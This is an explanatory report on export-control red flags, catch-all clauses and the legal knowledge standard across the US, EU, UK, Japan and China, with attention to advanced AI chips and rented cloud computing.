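# Export-control red flags and catch-all clauses, and how well they work for AI chips and cloud computing

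## What are red flags and catch-all clauses, and why were they introduced?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most of these controls apply to listed sensitive items. A catch-all clause requires a licence because of an item's final use or user, even if the item is not on any list. A red flag is a circumstance in a sale that should make the seller suspect a forbidden use, user or destination. A common American example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

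The example comes from guidance by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of US export controls, described dual-use items as "not inherently military in character" and noted a continuing dispute over how to tell them from arms.

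The bakery's order is not illegal in itself, but it is odd because a bakery has no obvious need for such equipment. There may be an innocent explanation, or the bakery may be buying for someone who could not have placed the order openly. The seller cannot tell which from the mismatch alone. The Commerce Department has reused the bakery example over the years with different goods. In BIS's *Red Flag Indicators*, a companion checklist, the bakery orders sophisticated computers. *"Catch All" Controls*, a speech by a Commerce official (Nilsson 2000), has it ordering a single high-performance computer.

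### Controlling an item and controlling a use

Suppose first that the lasers are on the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items that can need a licence. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, govern the sale. The seller finds the laser's classification number on the list, along with the reason for control, such as national security or missile technology. The seller then checks the Country Chart, a table of destinations against reasons for control. An X in the cell for that destination and reason means that the export needs a licence, unless a licence exception applies. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, only the item and the country matter at this stage, so the seller does not yet have to consider who the buyer is or how the lasers will be used.

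Now suppose the lasers are too ordinary to be on the list. The seller classifies them as EAR99, the category for items that fall under the regulations but have no entry of their own, and skips the Country Chart. Nilsson put the share of US exports in this category at over 95 per cent. A system based only on lists would place no further controls on these exports, whoever the buyer was.

Controls on use fill that gap. BIS tells sellers to establish five facts about a transaction: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last fact matters because financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project can also rule out a customer. The EAR contain ten general prohibitions based on these facts. The first three depend on the technical limits on the control list and on the Country Chart. The other seven restrict activities and,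 unless a provision states otherwise, apply to every item under the regulations, including EAR99 goods. Catch-all clauses belong to the fifth prohibition, which forbids unlicensed exports to certain end uses and end users. For example, an unlisted laser that could go to a bakery without a licence needs one if the seller knows that it will help to build a missile.

End use means what an item will finally be used for, and end user means who will finally use it. The end user is often someone other than the buyer. A distributor buys to resell, and a freight forwarder listed as a product's final destination is very unlikely to be its end user. Diversion is the movement of an item to a user, use or place other than the one declared or permitted. It can happen during shipment or years later, such as when the original buyer resells the item. The EAR therefore also cover reexports from one foreign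 country to another and transfers within a single foreign country.

Two further lists help sellers check who they are selling to. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Act authorises a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten US national security and foreign policy. A seller can check a customer's name against the Entity List in seconds, but a firm set up last month will not be on it. The second list, Country Group D:5, contains the places under a US arms embargo, including China. For export-control purposes, China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Several of the rules on chips name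 Macau alongside the group.

### Iraq and the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative

Nilsson dates the first US catch-all clause to the early 1980s. It covered exports with a direct or indirect link to nuclear weapons, reactors and fuels. Nilsson traces the concern behind it to the 1970s, when officials saw that common goods that normally needed no licence could help others make weapons of mass destruction.

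Export controls against chemical weapons began with lists. In 1984, after a UN mission confirmed that such weapons had been used in the Iran–Iraq war, a number of governments began to require licences for exports of particular chemicals. The following year, several countries began to harmonise those measures in an informal forum, the Australia Group, according to UNMOVIC, the UN body that later inspected Iraq for banned weapons. But a list of chemicals does not cover ordinary factory equipment. Nilsson recounts that before and during the Gulf War of 1991, the US government discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use items to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

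In 1990 Iraq was about to receive four furnaces for the stated purpose of making artificial limbs for war victims. Like the bakery's order, this one did not fit its stated purpose. *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons, reports that the furnaces would together have made a far larger production line than the work required. US officials believed that the line would have been suitable for making parts for atomic bombs and ballistic missiles, and that it would have surpassed the facilities at American weapons laboratories. The furnaces were already in their crates when the White House intervened. The Wisconsin Project attributes the need for such a late intervention to a change in the control lists. On 1 July 1990 Cocom, the committee through which the Western allies coordinated their export controls,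 had dropped thirty categories of equipment. The American nuclear catch-all was already some years old, but it depended on someone connecting the furnaces with a bomb, and the order had still reached the packing stage.

Export controls on Iraq failed partly because the lists had gaps, but also because officials approved sales they had reviewed. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* found from Commerce Department records that the department licensed more than $1.5 billion worth of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990. Most were dual-use items that could have helped to make nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. The sellers had applied for licenses, and officials had approved the sales after considering their claimed civilian purpose. A catch-all clause requires licenses for more sales but doesn't improve officials' decisions about them, so the Iraqi case supports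 catch-alls less fully than the usual account suggests.

The American response came within a few months. On 16 November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed an executive order on chemical and biological weapons, and in a letter about it Bush tied the need for stronger controls to events in the Persian Gulf. The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative followed on 13 December. As the White House announced it, the package had these main elements:

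- worldwide export controls on 50 chemicals that can serve to make chemical weapons;
- a licence requirement for exports that may be related to the development of missiles or of chemical and biological weapons, to match the one that already existed for nuclear weapons;
- civil and criminal penalties for US citizens who knowingly take part in activities that spread missile technology and chemical weapons.

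The initiative therefore both lengthened a list and added a catch-all. The December wording left unclear when the catch-all applied, since almost any pump or computer "may be related" to a missile. In a statement on the finished regulations on 7 March, the White House (1991) said that the controls apply to the conduct of American exporters and citizens when they "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign weapons programme. The government had planned to put the package into effect by 16 February. The implementing rules appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, on 13 March 1991, according to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991).

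Nilsson traces the "informed" half of the formula to complaints from exporters that they could not tell which users and uses worried the government. Officials therefore set up an interagency review, after which the Commerce Department could warn a company by letter or publish a foreign party's name. The exporter then counted as informed, regardless of what it had found out itself.

The US government also wanted to control fewer exports. With the end of the Cold War it removed many items from licensing, and by Nilsson's figures the number of individual licences that the department processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. Catch-all clauses offset this loosening, because goods could be exported freely by default while a licence requirement still applied in dangerous cases. The December 1990 announcement likewise combined new controls with faster licensing procedures and a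 presumption that the government would approve applications. At the same time, Bush approved several long-delayed exports of high-performance computers, chosen from applications for Brazil, India and China, on condition that strict safeguards kept the machines in peaceful civilian use. So when the modern catch-all began, it was already an open question whether a seller or a government could ensure that a powerful computer was used only for its declared purpose.

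Unilateral controls are weak because the buyer can go to a supplier in another country. The White House acknowledged this in March 1991 and set out to persuade its allies to impose controls too. In September, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the members of the Australia Group had agreed by May to control all 50 chemicals by the end of the year.

### How the clause, knowledge and red flags fit together

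A catch-all clause requires a seller to get a licence before exporting an item that the seller knows is meant for certain uses or users. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement just because some doubt remains. Red flags are warning signs that the seller should inquire further, and what the seller then knows depends on what the inquiry finds.

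This division of labour exists because, as Nilsson admits, a knowledge standard is hard on exporters, who see only an order form and perhaps a website, and have no intelligence service. BIS offers its guidance to help exporters with that standard, and states that the guidance neither changes nor interprets the regulations. The guidance has been in the EAR since at least March 1996, and had grown to 29 red flags by January 2026.

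If a laboratory that uses lasers every day orders more, and nothing else looks strange, the seller can rely on the customer's word. Under BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, the seller has no duty to check what the customer says unless there is a red flag or another part of the rules expressly requires it. A bakery ordering lasers is a red flag, so the seller has to ask what the lasers are for, who will use them and where they will end up, and then weigh the answers together with everything else in the file.

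If the bakery shows a convincing plan to engrave biscuits, the sale can go ahead. If it becomes evasive, the seller should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application, and wait for a response. If the seller ships anyway, the authorities may later treat the unexplained signs as knowledge of a forbidden use, and the shipment as a violation. Avoiding the answers does not protect the seller either. BIS warns against self-blinding, which means avoiding information that could reveal a forbidden use, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product.

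The arrangement relies on the seller to make the first judgement about a sale. More than nine in ten exports are outside the control list, so no agency could review them all, and usually only the seller has talked to the customer before the goods leave. However, the seller also earns money if the sale goes through.

### Advanced chips and rented computing power

An advanced chip here means a chip powerful enough for AI training to fall under the US advanced-computing controls, or a server that contains one. Unlike the bakery's unlisted lasers, these products are on the Commerce Control List, with chips under entry 3A090 and the computers built around them under 4A090. Catch-all clauses still matter because the list requires a licence only for some destinations and customers. A chip going to a country outside those limits is in much the same legal position as an unlisted laser, so whether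 it needs a licence depends on who will use it and for what.

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power, a service that US rules call Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). The customer sends data and programs over a network, the provider's chips run the programs in a data centre, and the provider sends back the results.

Red flags and catch-all clauses were designed around suspicious shipments, and they are harder to apply to advanced chips for two reasons. First, the same computing power that runs a shop's product recommendations can train models for weapons development or cyber-espionage, both among the dangers named in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An order for these chips therefore seldom looks clearly out of place. Second, a customer in an embargoed country can use the chips through a data centre in a third country, a route that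 BIS (2026) set out to close in November, without the chips themselves ever moving.

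## Which end uses trigger a catch-all clause, and how do countries differ?

The American catch-all clauses are in part 744 of the EAR, and most still use the "know or are informed" formula from 1991. Under this formula, a seller needs a licence if it knows an item is going to a forbidden use or user, or if BIS has told it in an "is informed" notice that the sale requires one.

BIS can issue a notice when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. This standard is lower than knowledge and lets the agency act on intelligence that no seller has. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), a print of part 744, allows only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration to make the decision. The official may give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The seller must stop any goods already in transit until it holds a licence. A seller cannot use the absence of a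 notice as a defence.

### The American clauses

Some clauses apply worldwide and others only to a few countries. Most cover every item subject to the EAR ("All" in the table), which means roughly anything in or from the United States, plus some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology.

| Section | Forbidden use or user | Where | Items | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
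| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives; nuclear plants outside international safeguards; enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and plutonium fuel even under safeguards | Everywhere except exempt countries such as Australia, Austria and Belgium | All | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.3 | Missiles and drones with a range of 300 km or more, or of unknown range | Country Group D:4, the countries of missile concern | All | Knowledge or notice |
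| 744.3 | Missiles and drones of any range for delivering weapons of mass destruction | Worldwide, apart from the government programmes of NATO's nuclear powers | All | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.4 | Chemical and biological weapons | Worldwide | All | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.4 | Whole plants for making certain precursors of chemical weapons | Outside the Australia Group | All | Knowledge or notice |
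| 744.5 | Nuclear propulsion for ships and submarines | Any foreign project | Technology only | Knowledge |
| 744.6 | Support by US persons for weapons of mass destruction, missiles or military intelligence | Depends on the use | Services, and goods outside the EAR | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.21 | Military end use or military end user | Belarus and Russia | All | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.21 | Military end use or military end user | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela | A list of specified items | Knowledge, or a notice for any item |
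| 744.22 | Military intelligence | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, and Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and North Korea | All | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers, advanced chip factories and chipmaking equipment | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Depends on the use | Knowledge or notice |
| 744.23 | Advanced chips for companies with headquarters in Group D:5 or Macau | Mainly third countries | Advanced chips | Knowledge or notice |

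The nuclear clause covers some legal activity, because the machines used for it can also enrich uranium for a bomb. A uranium enrichment plant under international inspection breaks no treaty, but an unlisted pump for it still needs a licence unless the plant is in an exempt country. The clause on chemical and biological weapons exempts no country.

The missile clause also applies to sellers who don't know the rockets' range. A seller who knows that its pump will help to make rockets in a Group D:4 country, such as China or Pakistan, needs a licence even if it doesn't know how far they fly. This rule is in *§ 744.3 Restrictions on certain rocket systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* use the word "catch-all" for this section. A similar provision covers chip factories in China. A seller of certain electronics-manufacturing items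 must apply for a licence if it knows that they will go to a factory making chips but cannot tell whether the factory makes advanced ones. Under both provisions, the seller must still know the other facts for the licence requirement to apply.

Section 744.5 is the narrowest of the clauses. It covers technology for nuclear-powered vessels, not ordinary goods, and does not provide for notices. American policy is to stay out of foreign naval reactor projects unless a formal agreement permits it, but to encourage civil projects in friendly countries.

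Section 744.6 restricts the activities of US persons. A US person is a citizen or permanent resident, a company organised in the United States, or anyone in the country. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) clarified that the licence requirement holds even when the item is not subject to the EAR. An American engineer in Dubai who arranges for a German pump to reach a missile plant in a Group D:4 country would therefore need a licence, even if the pump is not subject to the EAR. Support includes financing, freight forwarding and repair, as well as any work that the person knows may assist the forbidden use.

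BIS has also used this section to issue a notice that is effectively a general rule rather than a warning about one customer. In § 744.6(c)(2), BIS informs all US persons at once that they need a licence to ship or service certain items for advanced chip factories in China. The notice excludes individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer.

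The military clause covers everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but for China and four other countries it covers only the items listed in BIS's Supplement No. 2 to Part 744, such as depleted uranium shielding in shipments of more than 1,000 kilograms. A seller who knows that an EAR99 laser will help to build tanks therefore needs a licence under this clause if the factory is Russian, but not if it is Chinese. BIS can still require a licence for a particular sale by issuing a notice under the section, because such notices can cover any item.

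BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines military end users broadly, including the national police and any company whose work is meant to support a military end use. BIS publishes a list of these users, but the list is deliberately incomplete for those inside China, so sellers have to assess unlisted customers there themselves. The list is exhaustive for Chinese military end users located abroad, so the clause doesn't cover an unlisted subsidiary in Dubai.

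BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers any item intended for military intelligence and applies to Chinese buyers as fully as Russian ones. It names agencies such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial, so it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

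### The headquarters test

The supercomputer clause in Section 744.23 resembles the older clauses because it concerns a machine in a particular place. For advanced chips, BIS added a test based on the buyer's corporate family. BIS's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment* requires a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country, even when the chips are going somewhere else. The regulation's own example is a Chinese cloud provider with a site in a third country. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary for a data centre in Malaysia, even if the chips never go near China and their use is wholly commercial.

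The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023 as § 744.23(a)(3), but later became hard to find in the regulations. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide, moved the requirement for the most powerful tier of chips, 3A090.a, to § 742.6. The version of § 744.23(a)(3) that BIS posted the following month lists the lower tier, 3A090.b, but not 3A090.a. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A seller could reasonably have concluded that the headquarters test for the most powerful chips had lapsed with that rule.

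On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so it could not formally take effect until it went to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, and the two lawyers expected little practical change, but the decision gave exporters another reason to be unsure what the law was.

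On 31 May, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still need a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. It reasoned that the headquarters requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule had never covered the requirement. This reading is coherent, but it required exporters to treat a single provision of § 742.6 as enforced for some buyers and unenforced for all others, and BIS took a year to explain this.

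The move between sections may also have made the test stricter. Section 744.23 applies when the seller has knowledge, but the guidance describes the requirement under § 742.6 without that condition, as it would for an ordinary control on a listed item. An honest mistake about who owned the buyer was therefore no longer an obvious defence for sales of the top tier of chips.

Until further notice, BIS was not requiring "bona fide" data-centre operators already running such chips to stop using or servicing them. Rosenbaum and Levitt pointed out that the guidance did not define "bona fide". They advised sellers to check the corporate structure of both customers and end users, because an immediate customer in a permitted country can have a parent in a forbidden one.

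In its November 2026 rule, BIS removed the source of the confusion by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and it described the headquarters requirement as current law. The requirement is not a complete ban. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews some sales of advanced chips to China case by case, and applicants must list any remote users who are in China or have an ultimate parent there.

Sellers can check where a buyer or its parent is headquartered more easily than they can check what the buyer intends to do. Under a headquarters test, they do not have to decide whether a Chinese retailer's subsidiary will train a shopping model or a weapons model, because the sale needs a licence either way. The drawback is that harmless sales need licences too. The test also depends on formal corporate facts, which a buyer can arrange. On its own, it does not cover a Singaporean company with no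 Chinese parent that buys chips and rents them to Chinese customers, a gap that § 744.24 addressed in November 2026.

No such test applies to most other goods. BIS issued a rule in 2025 extending its end-user controls to companies at least half owned by parties on its lists, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, a seller can generally supply an ordinary laser without a licence to an unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List if the seller knows of no forbidden use.

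### What governments have agreed to control

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, of April 2004, requires all states to maintain effective controls over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, and to establish end-user controls and penalties. It does not mention catch-all clauses, and it defines related materials as those covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national lists. A government could therefore argue that a good list, together with checks on the users of listed goods, meets the obligation. When the American licensing agency, BIS, weighs an application under the nuclear clause, one factor is whether the recipient state has export controls of the kind described in paragraph 3 of the resolution.

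The supplier regimes, which are informal groups of exporting countries, went further. The Australia Group adopted a catch-all provision in 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Members agreed to require a licence for an unlisted item when the authorities have informed the exporter that the item may contribute to a weapons programme. An exporter that is aware of such a use should notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement, Cocom's successor, reached a similar understanding in 2003 for military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

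These commitments are political, and each government writes its own law. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but to none of the other three.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's catch-all is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, and it stays close to the regimes' wording. It covers unlisted dual-use items for three purposes:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles capable of delivering them;
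- military end uses in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without the necessary authorisation.

If a national authority has informed the exporter that an item is or may be for one of these purposes, the exporter needs an authorisation. If the exporter is aware of such a purpose without being told, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require one. An American seller with the same knowledge needs a licence automatically.

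EU member states differ on whether an exporter's suspicion is enough to require an authorisation. Article 4(3) allows each state to require one when the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" one of the listed purposes. In a state that does not use this option, exporters who suspect such a purpose but are not aware of one remain free to ship. The same sale can therefore need an authorisation in one EU country but not in another, even though both apply the same regulation.

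A similar problem makes it doubtful whether the military part of Article 4 applies to Chinese buyers at all. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of the Council, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council, but the EU's 1989 embargo on China is a political declaration by heads of government.

The United Kingdom based its catch-all controls on the earlier EU regulation, 428/2009, which it kept for Great Britain after leaving the EU. Northern Ireland applies the current EU regulation. The Export Control Order 2008 requires a licence if an exporter has grounds for suspecting that goods will be used for weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that they will not be. If those enquiries leave the question unanswered, the exporter still needs a licence.

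In May 2022 the UK also made clear that its military end-use control covers China by adding it to the list of destinations. It widened the control to cover unlisted goods for the armed forces, police and security services of embargoed destinations. To limit the burden on trade, the government applies the wider control only when it has informed the exporter. An exporter must therefore act on its own suspicion that goods are for a nuclear missile, but not on its own suspicion that they are for a police force.

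### Japan and China

Japan's system rests on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and on orders that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers. As with the American clauses, a government notice can trigger the controls. So can either of two tests that METI calls objective requirements. The use requirement applies when a contract or other information shows that the goods will help to develop or make weapons. The user requirement applies when the customer has a record of weapons development or appears on METI's Foreign End User List. An exporter can still sell to a listed customer without a licence if the goods are clearly not for a weapons purpose, and METI publishes a checklist for deciding that.

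Until recently, Japan's system was much weaker for conventional weapons. For countries that were neither in Group A (Japan's trusted partners) nor under UN arms embargoes, an exporter needed a licence only after a notice from METI. A revision that took effect on 9 October 2025 extended the objective requirements to these countries for a set of higher-risk items, which put more of the judgement on exporters. Because goods can pass through a trusted partner on their way elsewhere, the revision also allowed METI to issue notices for exports to Group A countries, which had been exempt from catch-all controls.

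China's catch-all is Article 12 of its Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020. An exporter of unlisted goods, technology or services must apply for a licence if it knows or should know, or if the authorities have notified it, that the export may endanger China's national security and interests, be used in weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or be used for terrorism. The weapons and terrorism triggers also appear in other countries' laws.

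That last ground has no equivalent in Article 4 or in the individual American clauses, each of which names a kind of weapon, user or facility. "Interests" could include an industrial advantage or a diplomatic dispute. An exporter can investigate whether a customer makes missiles but has no comparable way to find out whether Beijing will regard a sale as contrary to its interests.

### An unlisted vacuum pump

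Some vacuum pumps are too ordinary for any control list. Food companies use them in packaging, and missile makers can use them to draw air bubbles out of solid rocket fuel. In a hypothetical case, a trading firm orders one from a Group D:4 country that is under no arms embargo. The seller has heard a rumour that the firm supplies a programme to build missiles with a range of 1,000 kilometres that could carry nuclear warheads. The seller suspects that the rumour is true but does not know.

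| Seller's country | Seller only suspects | Seller knows the pump is for the missiles | Government has informed the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must look into the red flag; licence if a high probability remains | Licence | Licence |
| EU | No duty under the EU rule; licence where national law covers suspicion | Notification, and the authority decides | Licence |
| Great Britain | Licence, unless reasonable enquiries settle the doubt | Notification; shipping without a licence is not an option | Licence |
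| Japan | Licence if documents show a weapons use or a customer with a weapons record | Licence | Licence |
| China | Licence if the seller should have known of the risk | Licence | Licence |

For the American seller, believing that the trading firm deals with missile makers is different from believing that this pump will go to them, because Section 744.3 concerns the use of the item. The firm may also supply a biscuit factory, so the seller has to ask which customer the pump is for. If the order specifies the capacity of a propellant mixer and the firm then refuses to name the user, the seller's suspicion could become awareness of a high probability that the pump is for missile work.

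In Japan the seller might need a licence sooner, because the user requirement depends on the customer's record. If the customer's own brochure shows that it makes missile parts, the seller has to apply unless the pump is clearly for something else. A rumour alone would not require the seller to apply.

A seller in an EU country without a suspicion rule has the most freedom. It may lawfully ship the pump as long as it is not aware of an end use that triggers the clause, so it has little legal reason to find out more. A seller in Great Britain has a reason to make enquiries, because it can ship without a licence only if it does.

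Small changes to the facts alter the results. If the rockets were short-range artillery with no link to weapons of mass destruction, Article 4 would not apply, because the destination is not under an embargo. The American clause would not apply either if the seller knew the range was under 300 kilometres. If the seller could not find out the range but knew that the pump was for rockets, it would need an American licence. If the buyer were a Russian military contractor, the pump would need an American licence for any military purpose.

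### The case against catch-alls, and the problem with lists

Exporters mainly complain that catch-all clauses are vague. The American nuclear clause covers items that contribute "directly or indirectly", a phrase with no obvious limit. It could cover a pump that helps make a valve for a plant that makes reactor parts. Section 744.6 covers services that "may assist or benefit" a forbidden use. Competing companies that check a product's specifications against a control list get the same answer, but under a catch-all clause two careful companies can judge the same buyer differently, and the more cautious one loses the sale.

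Uneven application makes this worse, because the buyer of the pump can approach sellers in several countries and order from one where sellers have no duty to act on suspicion. American regulations partly allow for this. BIS normally presumes that it will deny a licence for a Chinese buyer under § 744.23, but it considers the application case by case if an equivalent foreign product is available outside the American rules. In that situation, a refusal would lose the American company the sale without stopping the buyer from getting an equivalent product.

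Lists are easy to design around because they are clear. In October 2022 BIS controlled chips that combined high computing power with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the A800, which kept the computing power of its A100 but cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal because its link speed was below the published threshold. A clause based on use sets no such threshold, and a pump with a slightly lower specification would still be suitable for a missile programme.

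The A800 also shows that a catch-all may have little effect in practice. The supercomputer clause was in force from October 2022 and covered chips below the list's threshold, but only if the seller knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer by its computing power and physical size. Nvidia openly sold the A800 to Chinese companies for about a year. BIS ended the sales in October 2023 by removing the speed of a chip's links from the list's criteria.

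## When does a seller legally know about a forbidden use?

Like most American catch-all clauses, the supercomputer clause applies only if the seller knows about the forbidden use or has received a notice from BIS. "Knowledge" has a broader meaning in the EAR than in everyday English, so a strong suspicion can be enough.

BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) quotes the definition of knowledge in part 772 of the EAR, which covers both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". A pump maker has positive knowledge if the buyer's engineer sends it a drawing of the rocket-fuel mixer that the pump will serve. Without a drawing, the pump maker may still be aware of a high probability that the pump is for rocket work if the delivery address is a rocket plant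 and the buyer refuses to name any other use. The EAR do not define "high probability" as a percentage.

Officials can rarely prove directly what a seller was thinking, so the definition lets them infer awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. This covers a sales manager who reads the rocket plant's address on the order and ships anyway, or who tells the clerk not to ask for an address.

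The definition also treats "reason to know" as a variant of "know", which causes some confusion because people can have reason to know something and still not notice it. It is therefore arguable whether the standard covers a careless seller who never became aware of anything. BIS tried to settle the point in 2004.

### The six steps

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* advises sellers to apply the standard in six steps:

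1. Look for red flags. The seller decides whether anything abnormal about the sale suggests a forbidden use, user or destination. BIS's lists of signs are only illustrations, so an oddity that appears on none of them can still count.
2. Inquire. A red flag obliges the seller to check the end use, end user or final destination. Until it has done so, it should not repeat the customer's statements in export documents or licence applications.
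3. Do not self-blind. A policy of avoiding bad news gives no protection, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor.
4. Train employees. Staff need to know how to handle a red flag, and the firm needs a procedure for getting their information to senior people who can judge it. BIS may regard the lack of one as a form of self-blinding.
5. Re-evaluate. After the inquiry, the seller looks at all the information again and decides whether there is a good explanation for the red flag. If there is, the sale can go ahead.
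6. Refrain, or ask BIS. If the seller is still concerned, it drops the sale or puts the facts to BIS and waits.

### Relying on the customer's word

A seller can generally rely on the customer's word when there are no red flags, which keeps compliance costs low in ordinary trade. A company that fills thousands of small pump orders cannot visit every factory that buys one, and nearly all of those factories are harmless.

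The drawback is that a seller's duty to inquire depends on what it has already noticed. Suppose two pump makers receive the same order. The first always asks new customers to describe their production line, gets an evasive answer and must resolve that red flag. The second takes orders through a web form that asks only for a delivery address and a card number. It notices nothing odd and ships the pump. The second company has lower costs, makes the sale and is in a safer legal position.

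The warning against self-blinding only partly corrects this incentive. It clearly applies to a company that stopped asking about end use after some awkward answers. It is harder to apply to a company that never asked, because BIS warns sellers against cutting off the normal flow of information but does not generally require them to gather more.

BIS has tried to impose a stronger duty in one situation, when a seller knows that a foreign party to the sale has an owner on the Entity List. Under an entry added to the guidance in September 2025, the seller had an "affirmative duty" to find out how large the owner's stake was, and might need a licence if it could not. BIS suspended the entry in November 2025, along with the rest of its rule on companies owned by listed parties.

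### General Prohibition Ten, notices and employees

A catch-all clause mainly covers what a seller knows before it ships, but General Prohibition Ten also covers what people learn afterwards. BIS's rule bars anyone from selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has broken the regulations in dealing with it, or is about to. A repair company that learns that a server was smuggled into China can break the law by fixing it, even if the company had nothing to do with the smuggling. The same definition of knowledge applies, so a manufacturer has to look for red flags in requests for repairs and upgrades as well as in new orders.

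An "is informed" notice overrides the seller's own view of the customer, even if that view is sincere. But when BIS notifies one supplier, the customer's other suppliers do not find out unless BIS also writes to them or publishes the customer's name.

BIS warns that an employee's knowledge can also count as the firm's and make it liable, even if its compliance department was unaware. The case is harder when no single employee knows enough. A warehouse clerk may know the delivery address, while only a lawyer in another office knows that the address belongs to a missile plant. Neither is aware of a high probability of a forbidden use. The company could argue that it did not know either, but BIS could answer that a firm with no procedure for combining such facts had blinded itself.

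### Civil and criminal liability

BIS can impose civil penalties for some violations without showing that the seller knew anything. A company that ships to a party on the Entity List without a licence commits a violation even if it made an honest mistake. Catch-all clauses work differently because the seller's knowledge, or a notice, creates the licence requirement.

A criminal conviction also requires wilfulness. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence lists acting "knowingly and willfully" as an element of the offence. Broadly, a seller acts wilfully if it knows that its conduct is unlawful. A seller that wrongly but honestly believes a sale needs no licence may owe a civil penalty but has not committed this crime.

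The Export Control Reform Act allows a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The dollar figure dates from 2025 because the White House budget office cancelled the usual inflation increase for 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*, 2026). The Act's criminal maximum is $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which could be worse than a fine for a large technology firm.

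### The 2004 proposal

In October 2004 BIS proposed to rewrite the definition of knowledge and to offer sellers some protection in return. *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have treated a seller as knowing of a forbidden use if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the use was "more likely than not", a phrase that would have replaced "high probability". BIS also wanted to delete the words "known to the person" from the passage on disregarding facts and make clear that officials could infer knowledge from other kinds of evidence.

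BIS maintained that the new phrase would not change its policy. In its experience, companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable, and either applied for a licence or gave up the sale. Cautious companies may well have behaved this way, but the two tests are different. A seller who sees a 55 per cent chance that a pump is for missiles thinks it more likely than not, but few people would call that a high probability. The reasonable-person test would also have covered a careless seller who noticed nothing.

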